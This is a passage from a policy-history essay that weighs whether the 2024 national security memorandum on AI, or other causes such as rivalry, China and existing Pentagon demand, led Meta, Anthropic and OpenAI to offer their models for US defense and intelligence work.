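Meta had made no comparable change. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* barred people from using the model in activities that risked death or bodily harm, and its first examples were "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage," along with anything covered by US arms-export rules. Meta kept the ban in the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and in the *Use Policy* for both Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, which Meta released in late September 2024, a month before Biden signed the memorandum.

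Like OpenAI's old rule, Meta's policy listed military use as an example of physically dangerous activity. A lawyer could have argued that the policy allowed a military office to use Llama to summarize personnel forms, since that put nobody at risk. But the policy also named espionage, so an intelligence agency would have had trouble reading it as permission.

Meta also had less control over what users did than OpenAI and Anthropic, which normally provided access through their own services or a cloud partner's. Anyone could download Llama and run it on their own computers, so a military office could have used it without Meta knowing. The ban mostly affected people who intended to follow it, which would include most agencies and contractors with legal staff.

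On September 18, 2024, Nick Clegg appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee. His prepared statement, *Testimony of Nick Clegg* (Clegg, 2024), was about how Meta protected elections from foreign interference. He said Meta had removed more than 200 networks of deceptive accounts since 2017, including some from Russia, Iran and China, and was working to label AI-generated images. He did not mention Llama or offer Meta's models to the military.

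Less than seven weeks later, Clegg announced that Meta was making Llama available for national security work. That he didn't mention such a plan at the September hearing is only weak evidence that Meta had none, since the hearing was about elections and a company may not want to reveal a deal it is still negotiating. Still, neither his testimony nor the Llama policies contain any sign that Meta was preparing to make this change.

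### What the Defense Department was already buying

The Defense Department had been studying generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, for more than a year before the memorandum. The CDAO ran Task Force Lima from mid-2023 to December 2024 to assess the technology, according to Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, said the department had found more than 180 possible uses for it. But in November 2023 she told reporters that most commercial systems were not mature enough to comply with the government's ethical principles for AI.

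Officials also had security concerns. According to a Washington Times report on OpenAI's policy change, DARPA program manager Alvaro Velasquez told a defense industry meeting in October 2023 that researchers he had funded got past ChatGPT's safeguards and obtained instructions for making a bomb. OpenAI was also helping DARPA with cybersecurity.

In a Brookings analysis of hundreds of federal AI contracts, Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024) found massive new investment by the Defense Department in 2022 and 2023. The larger awards went to companies that already specialized in this work. The Mack Institute lists a $250 million purchasing agreement in 2022 for Scale AI, which prepares data and tests AI systems. It also lists a five-year, $480 million contract for Palantir to work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone video and other battlefield data.

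Ten days before the memorandum was signed, Hays (2024) estimated in *The U.S. defense and homeland security departments have paid $700 million* that the Defense Department had awarded about $670 million to nearly 323 companies for AI projects in the two years since ChatGPT came out. Both figures were 20 percent higher than in 2021 and 2022.

Hays also found 83 active generative AI contracts that the government listed separately as "indefinite delivery vehicles," in which the amount of work and the delivery dates can change after signing. Each could be worth between $4 million and $60 million, or about $330 million to $5 billion in total.

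Lazzaro repeated these figures three days later without saying that they were potential amounts. Actual orders can be much smaller. Palantir's Maven contract, which was of the same type, could be worth up to $480 million, but the government's only current order under it was for $70 million. The 83 contracts are better evidence of how many projects the department was considering than of how much it would spend.

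Hays named no frontier developer as a holder of these contracts. Lazzaro thought OpenAI's work might be hidden because other companies were listed as the main contractors. That is possible, since Scale AI, a "preferred partner" of OpenAI, held one of the 83 contracts, a deal potentially worth $15 million to test AI tools for the Army. But the partnership alone doesn't show that any of the Army's money reached OpenAI.

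On November 27, a month after the signing, Hays reported that the Air Force, various intelligence groups and other parts of the department were testing models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, according to several people with knowledge of the matter. Most of the military's work with generative AI still appeared to be small. Hays gave no starting dates, so some of the tests may have begun after the memorandum. Any test of Llama that began before Meta's November announcement would seem to have conflicted with Meta's published policy, unless the company had given permission privately.

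Before the memorandum, the Defense Department was already looking for uses for generative AI and paying hundreds of companies for various kinds of AI work. Biden's memorandum may have led agencies to buy more frontier models, or to buy them sooner, but it did not create their interest.

### Who had changed their rules by October 24

OpenAI had removed its ban on military use for all customers in January 2024, though it still prohibited weapons development. Anthropic had made exceptions for selected agencies by June. Meta had not changed its published policies.

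After employees protested Google's part in Project Maven in 2018, the company promised not to develop AI for weapons but said it would not give up military work altogether, as Hays recounted in November 2024. Google's principles at that time also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms.

The permission explanation therefore fits OpenAI and Anthropic poorly, because both loosened their rules before the government had published the limits that were supposed to reassure them. They might have expected those limits, since both changes came after Biden's October 2023 order calling for the memorandum. But neither company mentioned the coming memorandum when it explained its decision, and OpenAI cited a DARPA project that began before that order. Of the three companies that made announcements after Biden signed NSM-25, only Meta still had its original ban on military use at the time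 of the signing, so its decision is the most likely to have depended on the memorandum.

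## What did Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI announce, and what does the timing show?

Meta and its partners announced Meta's decision eleven days after NSM-25 was signed. That decision is the most likely of the three to have depended on the memorandum, so it matters a good deal how long they had been preparing before the announcement.

### Meta makes an exception for the United States

Clegg named fourteen companies that would help bring Llama to government agencies. They included the cloud and database companies Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and Snowflake, the consultancies Deloitte and Booz Allen, and the military suppliers Lockheed Martin, Leidos, Palantir and Anduril. Meta was letting these companies adapt the model for agencies, host it on secure clouds and build it into their own software. It wasn't selling the government a product, since anyone can download Llama for free.

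Clegg described several projects as already under way. Oracle was using Llama to pull together aircraft maintenance documents so technicians could find faults sooner. Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities, a use much closer to combat. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024), published the same day, introduced a version of Llama 3 customized for national security work and available only in controlled government environments. Lockheed Martin (2024) announced that it had added Llama to LMText Navigator, a tool for processing large amounts of data on a customer's or company's own premises.

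Meta left the ban in its policy and treated the new work as an exception, according to Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes*. The exception also covered Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes partnership. Israel was not on the list, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, so the ban still applied there.

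Meta announced no conditions on what the permitted agencies could do. NDTV reported that Meta would have no say in how they used Llama, and a spokesperson said that countries were responsible for using AI ethically and in line with international law. Anthropic's June terms for intelligence agencies had been stricter. Meta could have set such terms too, though it would have struggled to enforce them on models that run on other people's computers.

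AIhub's *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024) objected that the decision appeared to contravene Meta's own policy and posed a moral dilemma for everyone who uses Llama. The moral objection is the stronger one, since a company can make exceptions to its own policy. Clegg credited the strengths of open-source software to the thousands of developers around the world who contribute to it, and some of them presumably did not want to help the US military.

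Explaining the decision, Clegg wrote that Meta owed much of its success to American values and wanted to support the country's security. He predicted that one open-source standard for AI would spread around the world, as Linux and Android had, and argued that it should be American rather than Chinese. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, counted thirteen uses of "open source" in the body of the post and thought the post's main purpose might be to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the right one.

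The Open Source Initiative, which coined the term "open source", had just published a definition of open-source AI that excluded Llama. Meta did not disclose the model's training data, and it restricted what people could do with the model, including by banning military use.

Meta also had a commercial reason. NDTV reported that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors the week before Meta's announcement that he was trying to get "the public sector to adopt Llama across the US government." He said this within about a week of the memorandum's signing, so the date alone can't show whether he had the idea before then, but the campaign he described covered the whole government, not just defense agencies.

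### The report on China's military use of Llama

On November 1, three days before Clegg's post, Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built a tool from Llama. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a June paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers made ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions, by further training a mid-sized version of Llama 2 on military dialogues. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions.

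Pomfret and Pang could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the paper did not specify whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that it achieved much, because the researchers had added only 100,000 dialogue records. Most comparable models train on trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The reporters also found a paper by two researchers at a Chinese state aviation company who had used Llama 2 in work on electronic warfare, and another on using Llama in policing.

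Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorized and violated Meta's policy. It also called the role of one outdated American model "irrelevant" given how much China was already investing in AI. GZERO Media reported that Meta had taken action against the developers but had not specified what. Because people can copy the model freely, it is hard to see what action would have had much effect.

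The report was a political problem for Meta regardless of what ChatBIT could do. Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited it as a reason to pass a bill that would extend export controls to AI, Meyer wrote, and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party said it had taken note. Two people with knowledge of the company said in the Deccan Herald article that the report heightened Meta executives' existing fears of harsh regulation of open-source AI. Three days after the report, Meta offered Llama to the American military, which allowed it to argue that open models could help the United States as well as China.

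Closeness in time does not establish a cause. The Reuters report came eight days after the memorandum, closer to Meta's announcement, and put direct pressure on Meta. But Meyer doubted that Meta was reacting to it, because a company could hardly assemble so many partnerships in a couple of days. He thought Meta was partly motivated by the kind of hostility the report had aroused, which existed before the report.

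The same reasoning applies to the memorandum. Eleven days is also very little time to line up fourteen companies, several of which had working software to show, which suggests that Meta had decided to support national security work before October 24. Meta could still have decided late when to announce it, or how openly to set the old ban aside.

### Anthropic goes through Palantir

On November 7, Anthropic and Palantir announced that US defense and intelligence agencies could use the Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI Platform, software that applies language models to an organization's own data. The platform ran in Palantir's Impact Level 6 environment on Amazon's cloud. The deal gave intelligence agencies newer models than Anthropic had offered them in June and added defense agencies as customers.

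The companies expected agencies to use Claude to process large amounts of data, spot patterns, and review and prepare documents, according to the Business Wire release. They also said it would help officials make better decisions in urgent situations while "preserving their decision-making authorities." That phrase was the closest they came to stating a limit, and they did not list prohibited uses or explain how Anthropic's existing restrictions would apply to Palantir's customers.

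Kate Earle Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, said the company was proud to bring responsible AI to classified environments and that Claude would improve intelligence analysis and make agencies more efficient. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said an American insurer had used Claude and Palantir's software to cut a two-week process to three hours. Neither mentioned China, so Anthropic's is the only one of the three announcements that reads mostly like a business product launch.

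The companies also said that Claude became available on Palantir's platform "earlier this month," so access began between November 1 and November 7, eight to fourteen days after Biden signed the memorandum. They didn't say when their talks began.

The talks probably began before October 24. The companies had to agree on terms, connect Claude to Palantir's software and install it on a restricted network, which would be remarkably quick work for two weeks. But much of the groundwork already existed. Claude was available on Amazon's government cloud, Palantir had its accreditation, and the Amazon service used to run Claude had also been approved. Palantir's August arrangement with Microsoft had used the same platform, according to Gizmodo's *Palantir adds an AI company to its arsenal*. This groundwork makes a short project more plausible, but the Microsoft arrangement also shows that Palantir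 was adding outside models to its platform before the memorandum.

On November 12, the Washington Times (2024) discussed the deal in the context of NSM-25 but did not claim that one had caused the other. It described AI projects across the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, some of which began before the memorandum. The Defense Department had developed its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, for its unclassified network. In October, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said her team had put a version of it on a secret network. Military users were therefore already trying language models on classified systems, and Anthropic and Palantir were offering them a more capable one.

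Palantir's platform remained important to Anthropic. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reported that Claude was still one of the few frontier models available for classified use in early 2026. Agencies got it through Palantir's platform or Amazon's Top Secret cloud.

### OpenAI joins Anduril

OpenAI's announcement came almost a month later and involved work closer to combat. On December 4, OpenAI and Anduril said they would work on systems that protect American and allied troops from drones. OpenAI's models would quickly combine urgent data to give operators a clearer picture of what was in the air, and the companies planned to train them on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations. An Anduril spokesperson told Defense One that OpenAI's tools would become part of Lattice, the software Anduril uses to connect its sensors and weapons (*Can OpenAI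 power military drone defenses?*, 2024). The Defense Department was already experimenting with Lattice in the Pacific and the Middle East.

Unlike Anthropic and Palantir, OpenAI and Anduril had no finished product to offer. They said they would "explore" how the most advanced models could help and disclosed no financial terms. Sherwood News' *OpenAI strikes deal with Anduril to bring its AI to the battlefield* reported that the systems would use GPT-4o and o1. But in the release, which ASDNews republished, the companies named those models only as examples of what OpenAI makes.

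The companies were also vague about limits. They promised robust oversight and protocols that emphasized trust and accountability, but did not say who would provide the oversight. The stated purpose was defensive, but they listed "legacy manned platforms" alongside drones among the aerial threats facing US forces. Altman had hesitated over the case of such piloted aircraft at Brookings in May.

Both companies presented the deal as part of the race with China. They warned that the United States could lose the technological edge on which its security had long depended, and Anduril wrote on X that "America needs to win," as The Washington Times (2024) reported on the day of the announcement. Altman said OpenAI supported US-led efforts to make AI uphold democratic values. The phrase "democratic values" was far too common by then to show where Altman got it. Biden had used similar language in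 NSM-25, and Clegg had also written about democratic values.

The Pentagon's need for better drone defenses didn't come from the memorandum either. The Washington Times reported that the military was struggling to counter small drones while trying to field thousands of its own by August 2025 under the Replicator program. According to CTech, Anduril signed a $200 million contract in November to supply drone defenses to the Marine Corps. Defense One suggested that the OpenAI deal might be connected to another new Anduril contract, worth $100 million, for software that gathers and organizes battlefield data. If so, OpenAI was joining work the Pentagon had already agreed to pay for. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Defense One's questions.

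### What OpenAI's employees objected to

Some OpenAI employees criticized the deal on the company's internal forums the same day. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarized their messages, which the Washington Post had reported. Employees doubted that OpenAI could restrict its technology to stopping drones, and asked how it would prevent use against aircraft with people aboard. One accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer, and another worried about the company's reputation. Some employees supported the partnership.

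Executives replied that the work was only for defensive systems. They also argued that democratically elected governments needed advanced technology because authoritarian states would pursue military AI anyway. Some employees answered that the United States also supplies weapons to authoritarian allies.

The employees' doubts were reasonable. Software that identifies and tracks aircraft can help a military shoot down piloted planes as well as drones, and Anduril was also developing drones that could carry out lethal attacks on their own. OpenAI would have needed contract terms or technical controls to keep the work defensive, and it had made neither public.

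When OpenAI employees asked about safeguards, executives appealed to democracy and the threat from authoritarian states, according to The Decoder. The account doesn't mention them citing Biden's AI Framework, which suggests that the framework wasn't what made defense work acceptable inside the company. But the account is short and secondhand, so they may have cited the government's rules elsewhere in the discussion. The framework also wouldn't have settled the employees' main question, because it doesn't ban using AI against piloted aircraft.

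Staff opposition had been much more damaging to Google in 2018, but it continued in 2024. Axios noted that employees of Google's DeepMind signed a letter against military work that summer. Hays reported that layoffs across the technology industry had discouraged employees from protesting and given companies more freedom to pursue military business. Companies therefore had less need of a presidential document to reassure their staff.

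### None of the companies mentioned the memorandum

Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention NSM-25 in their announcements, and neither did their partners in the two joint releases. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because companies write announcements to attract customers and improve their reputations, and seldom explain in them how they reached a decision. Meta and Anthropic also published in the week of a presidential election, when praising a document signed by the outgoing president might have seemed unwise.

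Still, the companies could easily have cited the memorandum, and doing so would have helped their sales pitch. Biden had just told the agencies they wanted as customers that adopting AI was urgent.

Clegg cited one government commitment on military AI, writing that countries should follow the principles in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States and many of its allies had endorsed. The declaration predated NSM-25, in which Biden referred to it. If the AI Framework had persuaded Meta to lift its ban, one might expect Clegg to have cited that instead, since the White House had published it only days earlier and it listed prohibited uses. But he may have left it out because it bound only American agencies, and Meta was also opening Llama to allied governments.

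### The announcements against the memorandum's deadlines

On December 4, Sherwood News explicitly attributed the announcements to Biden administration policy, reporting that AI companies had been "tripping over each other" to announce military work since the administration gave the "all clear" for using AI in national security. However, Biden had not lifted any prohibition on the companies. Sherwood News also noted that OpenAI had removed its own military ban in January, nine months before the memorandum.

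Biden set deadlines for many of the tasks in NSM-25, and these can be compared with the dates of the announcements. The table shows the number of days from the signing.

| Day | Date | What happened or was due | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | October 24, 2024 | Biden signs NSM-25, and the White House publishes the AI Framework | Companies can respond to the signal and to the government's limits |
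| 8–14 | November 1–7 | Claude becomes accessible in Palantir's platform | The technical work is finished |
| 11 | November 4 | Meta announces its exception | No purchasing deadline has passed |
| 14 | November 7 | Anthropic and Palantir announce their deal | No purchasing deadline has passed |
| 30 | November 23 | Deadline to set up the working group on buying AI | The group can start on its recommendations |
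| 41 | December 4 | OpenAI and Anduril announce their partnership | The working group may be eleven days old |
| 45 | December 8 | Deadline to form the coordination group | Agencies can start aligning their policies |
| 180 | April 22, 2025 | Deadline for agencies' own guidance on AI in national security systems | Agencies have detailed rules to follow |
| 210 | May 22, 2025 | Deadline for recommendations on purchasing rules | Officials can consider changing the rules |

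Easier purchasing under the memorandum could not have produced any of the three deals. The working group's recommendations were not due until more than five months after OpenAI's announcement. The group could have started early, but it would still have been writing recommendations when the deals were announced. All three developers also relied on contractors that already knew how to sell to the government, which suggests that the deals did not depend on easier purchasing.

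The coordination group doesn't explain the announcements any better. Biden told the chief AI officers of eleven agencies to form it to align their rules for accrediting, buying and using AI, and one of its possible projects was a faster way to acquire AI. The deadline for forming it fell four days after the last announcement. Officials were already coordinating before that deadline. The Washington Times reported in November that chief AI officers from the eighteen intelligence agencies were meeting in a council to agree on common practices. But that work concerned standards, and there is no sign that the council bought anything.

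New demand from agencies is harder to rule out, because Biden's instructions to keep in touch with AI companies and speed up approvals had no deadline, so agencies could act on them immediately. An official who read the memorandum on October 24 could have called Palantir the next day to press it to get Claude running. That might have brought the launch forward by days or weeks, but only if Palantir and Anthropic had nearly finished. A similar call to Meta could have hurried its announcement, but would not have created its fourteen partnerships.

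OpenAI had more time. Two companies could probably agree to explore a joint project in 41 days, especially if they didn't have to deliver anything or settle the terms of a government contract. It is therefore possible that an agency, newly told to adopt AI quickly, encouraged Anduril to find a partner. But no reporting supports this, and the demand for drone defenses had other sources.

### How long the companies had been preparing

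None of the companies disclosed when its negotiations began, so the best evidence is the work they had already done. This evidence is strong for Meta. Scale AI had configured and fine-tuned Defense Llama "over the last year," according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024). By the day of Meta's announcement, military and national security officials were trying it in several classified environments, and some of its uses were already operational.

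Scale AI can't have spent the whole year on Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024. But even if it started from scratch with that version, it had about six months to work on the model before Biden signed NSM-25 on October 24. It also had to get the model onto classified networks, which would have been very hard between then and November 4.

Scale AI was preparing Defense Llama, a military version of Llama, while Meta's policy still banned military use. Meta was an investor in Scale AI, as Meyer noted, and the two companies published their announcements on the same day, so Meta had probably known about the project for some time and either approved it privately or let it continue. Scale AI might also have gone ahead in the hope that Meta would agree later. In either case, Scale AI was building the product before the memorandum, and afterward Meta only had to make an exception to its policy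 and announce it.

This weakens the strongest argument that the memorandum had an influence. Meta's formal change came after October 24, but it legitimized work that was already well advanced. The AI Framework could still have helped Meta's lawyers or executives decide to make the exception, since they needed little time to write it. Nobody at Meta has been reported as saying so, and the company did not make the exception conditional on agencies following the AI Framework.

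Anthropic and Palantir most likely agreed on their deal during the summer or early fall of 2024. Anthropic had negotiated special terms for intelligence agencies by June, and Palantir offered a competitor's models in August. Anthropic's own models were running in Palantir's secret-level environment within two weeks of the memorandum's signing. The timing of the deal is an inference from how much the two companies had to do, and a document or an interview could prove it wrong.

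The evidence on OpenAI is more limited because Bloomberg Law's report covers the company's general search for national security work, not its talks with Anduril, which could have started before or after October 24. Anduril was also on Meta's November list of partners, so it was working with at least one other AI model while it arranged the deal with OpenAI.

Palantir appears in both Meta's and Anthropic's announcements, and Amazon's cloud supported both. These contractors already knew which agencies wanted language models and had the security approvals to deliver them. They may well have approached the developers first. If they did, their own sales plans could explain why several deals came together in the same few weeks, without any instruction from the White House.

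The timing doesn't rule out the memorandum as a signal to the companies. Biden's message was public from the first day, and any of them could have decided that this was a good moment to announce work it had kept quiet about. They may also have prepared in advance, since Scale AI began its year of work on Defense Llama around the time Biden called for the memorandum. But Scale AI already had a large purchasing agreement with the Defense Department from 2022, which gave it enough reason to build military software without a presidential order.

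## Did the memorandum move the companies, or did other causes?

The best evidence that NSM-25 influenced a developer is *OpenAI's approach to AI and national security*, which OpenAI (2024) published on October 24, 2024, the day Biden signed the memorandum. OpenAI called the memorandum "an important step forward" and wrote that the White House's new framework "opens up the potential to support more national security work" in the United States and allied countries, in a way that stayed true to the company's mission.

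If the government's limits on its own conduct made defense work acceptable to a company, the company would probably write something like this. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention the memorandum when they announced their deals in November and December, but OpenAI had already given it some credit in writing.

### What OpenAI had already decided

In the same statement, OpenAI wrote that it had built a framework for judging national security partnerships "over the past several months." Its Product Policy and National Security teams reviewed each proposed use against the company's policies and a set of values, including safety and accountability. OpenAI probably expected such proposals, since it had set up a national security team and a formal review.

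OpenAI also listed work it was already doing. It was helping DARPA with cybersecurity and supplying ChatGPT to the US Agency for International Development, whose staff used it to reduce paperwork. It was also researching bioscience with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and hoped to build on that partnership at other national laboratories.

In its sentence about the White House framework, OpenAI used the word "more", crediting the White House with widening the range of work the company could do. OpenAI had become willing to do such work months earlier, so this supports only the weaker version of the claim about the memorandum.

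The new work OpenAI proposed was also modest. It suggested scientific research, logistics, translation and summarizing, and studying how to reduce harm to civilians. It did not mention helping troops shoot down drones, though it announced a partnership with Anduril to do that six weeks later. The talks with Anduril may not have started yet, or OpenAI may have left out its most sensitive plan.

OpenAI also had reasons to be polite. Before discussing military uses, it praised the memorandum's attention to chips, power generation and data centers, all of which it needed. But it could have done so without adding that the framework opened up more security work. Most likely, the government's rules gave OpenAI's policy staff a better argument for partnerships they were already considering.

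### A year's notice

Companies knew the memorandum was coming. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces it to section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, in which Biden told national security officials in October 2023 to prepare a memorandum to guide the adoption of AI and address its use by adversaries. Buchanan said in The Cipher Brief's interview *White House Top AI Advisor on Disinformation, China Threats* that the memorandum was one of the things officials were working on "right now" and that they wanted to make sure the government harnessed the technology.

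OpenAI's statement dates its review process to "several months" before October 2024, which means the spring or summer of that year. By then, any company that followed AI policy knew roughly what the White House was preparing. OpenAI may have set up the process independently of the memorandum or to prepare for it.

The work with DARPA began before the executive order, so the order did not prompt it. OpenAI and Anthropic also loosened their own rules before they could read the limits the government set on itself, so they were probably not waiting for those limits.

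The Defense Department was already studying generative AI and awarding hundreds of AI contracts, so a developer could see the demand without foreseeing the memorandum. A company may still have prepared early because it expected agencies to buy more AI once the president told them to, but that expectation probably explains little that the department's own buying doesn't.

### What the White House discussed with developers

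Biden's officials were in regular contact with the developers. In his speech introducing NSM-25, Sullivan said he had spent four years meeting "lab CEOs and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centers). He said he had asked them and others what to expect from AI, and had heard predictions ranging from continued exponential growth to a plateau. He also previewed a separate policy on the spread of AI chips abroad, which he said came partly from a year of conversations with industry.

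The accounts of how officials wrote the memorandum are less detailed. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), an official described "a policy process over the last year or so" and didn't mention developers taking part. Buchanan said executives came to the White House in September 2024 to talk about electricity and construction, as part of work the memorandum would later order. None of these accounts describes a developer commenting on a draft, or an official asking for help with defense in return for help with data centers.

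OpenAI and Anthropic had another link to the government through the AI Safety Institute. They had agreed to let the institute test their models before release. Buchanan told CSIS in December that staff at the companies were grateful for help from Energy and Defense Department experts, because the staff knew little about some dangers, such as how AI might assist work with biological agents. These contacts could have built trust between developers and security officials, and trust may help a company decide to sell to the military. But the institute studied whether models were dangerous, and Meta, which opened Llama to defense agencies, does not appear in Buchanan's account of the testing.

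OpenAI's quick response is weak evidence that it knew the memorandum's contents beforehand. The White House briefed reporters the evening before and embargoed the news until 6 a.m., yet OpenAI published a considered statement the same day that covered the provisions on chips and power. It may have seen a summary, or its staff may just have written quickly.

### Officials who later joined the developers

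Several of Biden's AI officials went on to work for the companies. Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council from 2021 to 2025, including on AI and competition with China, and then became Anthropic's head of national security policy, according to his Aspen Security Forum biography, *Tarun Chhabra*. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that by May 2025 Anthropic had hired both Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, who had directed the AI Safety Institute, and that Buchanan was advising the company on safety and other matters.

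OpenAI also hired a former Biden national security official, Sasha Baker, who had been acting under secretary of defense for policy and had worked on the National Security Council staff. She and Chhabra discussed their jobs at the two companies in a Stanford FSI interview, *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*.

At least one of these people, Buchanan, worked directly on the memorandum. He said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that "we worked on" it, and recalled its argument that agencies had to adjust to AI's shift toward general-purpose models. Chhabra's job was close to the subject, but his biography doesn't mention the memorandum.

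Chhabra, Kelly and Buchanan were all still in government when Anthropic announced its partnership with Palantir, so their later hiring does not link the White House to the deals. The deal could have led to the hires, since a company with customers on classified networks needs people who understand them.

Anthropic also had this kind of expertise earlier. Michael Sellitto, its head of geopolitics and security, held that post before the memorandum and had been a cybersecurity director on the National Security Council staff from 2015 to 2018, according to SCAI's *Michael Sellitto*, a profile from an AI conference in Singapore. The company has since looked well beyond Biden's staff:

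- In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) set up an advisory council of eleven former senators and senior security officials, to help it find uses for AI that would strengthen the United States and close allies.
- It later put a policy official from Trump's first term on its board, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*.
- James Baker, who once led the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's long-range strategy office, joined in 2026. He told Defense One (2026) that he wanted to study how AI that improves itself might threaten existing institutions.

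Anthropic appears to have wanted experienced people from Washington in general, more than people connected with one memorandum.

The hires do point to how much the officials and the developers already had in common. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the strongest technical signal of AI's importance came in 2020, in a paper on scaling laws by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. Scaling laws describe how models improve as developers train them with more computing power. He and a few colleagues, including Chhabra, entered the White House in 2021 convinced of AI's importance, and used that conviction to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China. Research by Anthropic's future founders had therefore shaped the officials' thinking more than three years before those officials produced NSM-25.

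Critics have described this closeness as improper. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Buchanan came to the White House on loan from Georgetown University, where he worked at CSET. Between 2019 and 2021, CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz alleged that large AI companies were using such arrangements to influence policy from the inside.

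Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them. Its main example was the chip export controls, and it offered no evidence that Anthropic or its investors had asked for a defense memorandum. The story adds to the evidence that officials and developers shared a view of AI, but it doesn't show who, if anyone, turned that view into military contracts.

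### What the companies stood to gain

The simplest rival explanation is that the companies wanted revenue, which OpenAI in particular needed. The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach* noted in its coverage of the October 24 statement that OpenAI was planning to restructure as a for-profit business, which made some experts doubt that it would keep to its stated values.

But the defense money available in 2024 was small next to what the industry was spending. Hays had put the Defense Department's AI awards at about $670 million over two years, divided among hundreds of companies. Gregory Allen of CSIS, interviewing Buchanan that December, said that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Amazon planned to spend about $300 billion on data centers and energy in 2025 alone. Vivek Chilukuri pointed out in CNAS (2024) that frontier developers sold mostly to other private companies and to foreign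 governments, unlike traditional arms makers, which depend on one government.

Later contracts were more attractive. Chatham House, a London think tank, cites an estimate that large technology companies signed $53 billion in Pentagon contracts between 2018 and 2022. A developer that wanted part of such spending had reason to get onto classified networks early, even if its first sales barely covered the cost.

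The companies also wanted Washington's help getting permits and electricity for data centers, which mattered more to them than defense contracts. Buchanan said companies had told the White House that permitting was getting faster. A developer that depends on the government for its power supply has a reason to be useful to the government. NSM-25 could have strengthened that reason by treating data centers as a national security matter, although Biden attached no condition to the help and the White House had begun discussing it with the companies before the memorandum.

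### Rivalry between developers

The companies were also watching each other. By August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had both loosened their rules, and GPT-4 was on offer for classified work. A developer that stayed out risked letting competitors become the standard choice for government users, who would train their staff and build their software around rival models.

Meta had the most to lose from waiting. It was the last of the three to keep its ban, and contractors such as Scale AI were already adapting Llama for military customers who could choose another model. Clegg hoped Llama would become a worldwide standard, which would be harder if the US government had settled on Claude or GPT-4. Competition explains Meta's change at least as well as the memorandum does, and also explains why a company would make its exception public.

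OpenAI wrote on October 24 that it wanted to help set the norms for using AI in national security. A company can do that only by taking part, so OpenAI had another reason not to leave the work to others. None of the three companies has said that a competitor's deal prompted its own, so rivalry as a motive is an inference from the order of events and the companies' obvious interests. The inference is strong because rivalry could have moved them without any hidden conversation with the White House.

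Google's history also makes it seem less likely that the memorandum was decisive. The company never gave up military work altogether after the Project Maven protests, and it was helping DARPA more than a year before Biden signed the memorandum.

### China and the wars already under way

Competition with China affected both Biden and the companies, though the companies didn't always mention it. OpenAI wrote on October 24 that democracies should lead in AI and that the technology could help them "deter adversaries," but it didn't name China. By December, OpenAI and Anduril were warning about a race with China. Of the two November announcements, only Meta's mentioned China.

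The US rivalry with China was older than the memorandum. Biden had restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zeng (2025) argues in *ChatGPT as a security threat* that ChatGPT's success made the Chinese government anxious about falling behind and about threats to its ideology and hold on power. By competing for ordinary customers, American companies had worsened the tension that they later gave as a reason for helping the military.

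China is therefore a good candidate for a shared cause. It would have given Biden a reason to write the memorandum and the companies a reason to offer help, without either having to influence the other. But China had been a concern for years. It can explain why companies would turn toward defense work at some point, but by itself it doesn't explain why they did so in the autumn of 2024.

The war in Ukraine had also drawn technology companies toward military work and shown how dangerous cheap drones could be. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, discussed the war on the day of the Anduril announcement, just after Biden had signed a 71st package of military aid for Ukraine.

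### The election as a cause and as a test

Trump's victory on November 5 gave companies a new reason to advertise defense work. On December 5, the day after OpenAI and Anduril announced their partnership, Palantir signed an agreement with Shield AI, which develops autonomous aircraft. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir and Shield AI Partner on AI-Enabled Military Aircraft* (2024) described the two contractors as racing to benefit from the incoming administration's "enthusiasm for Silicon Valley-backed companies."

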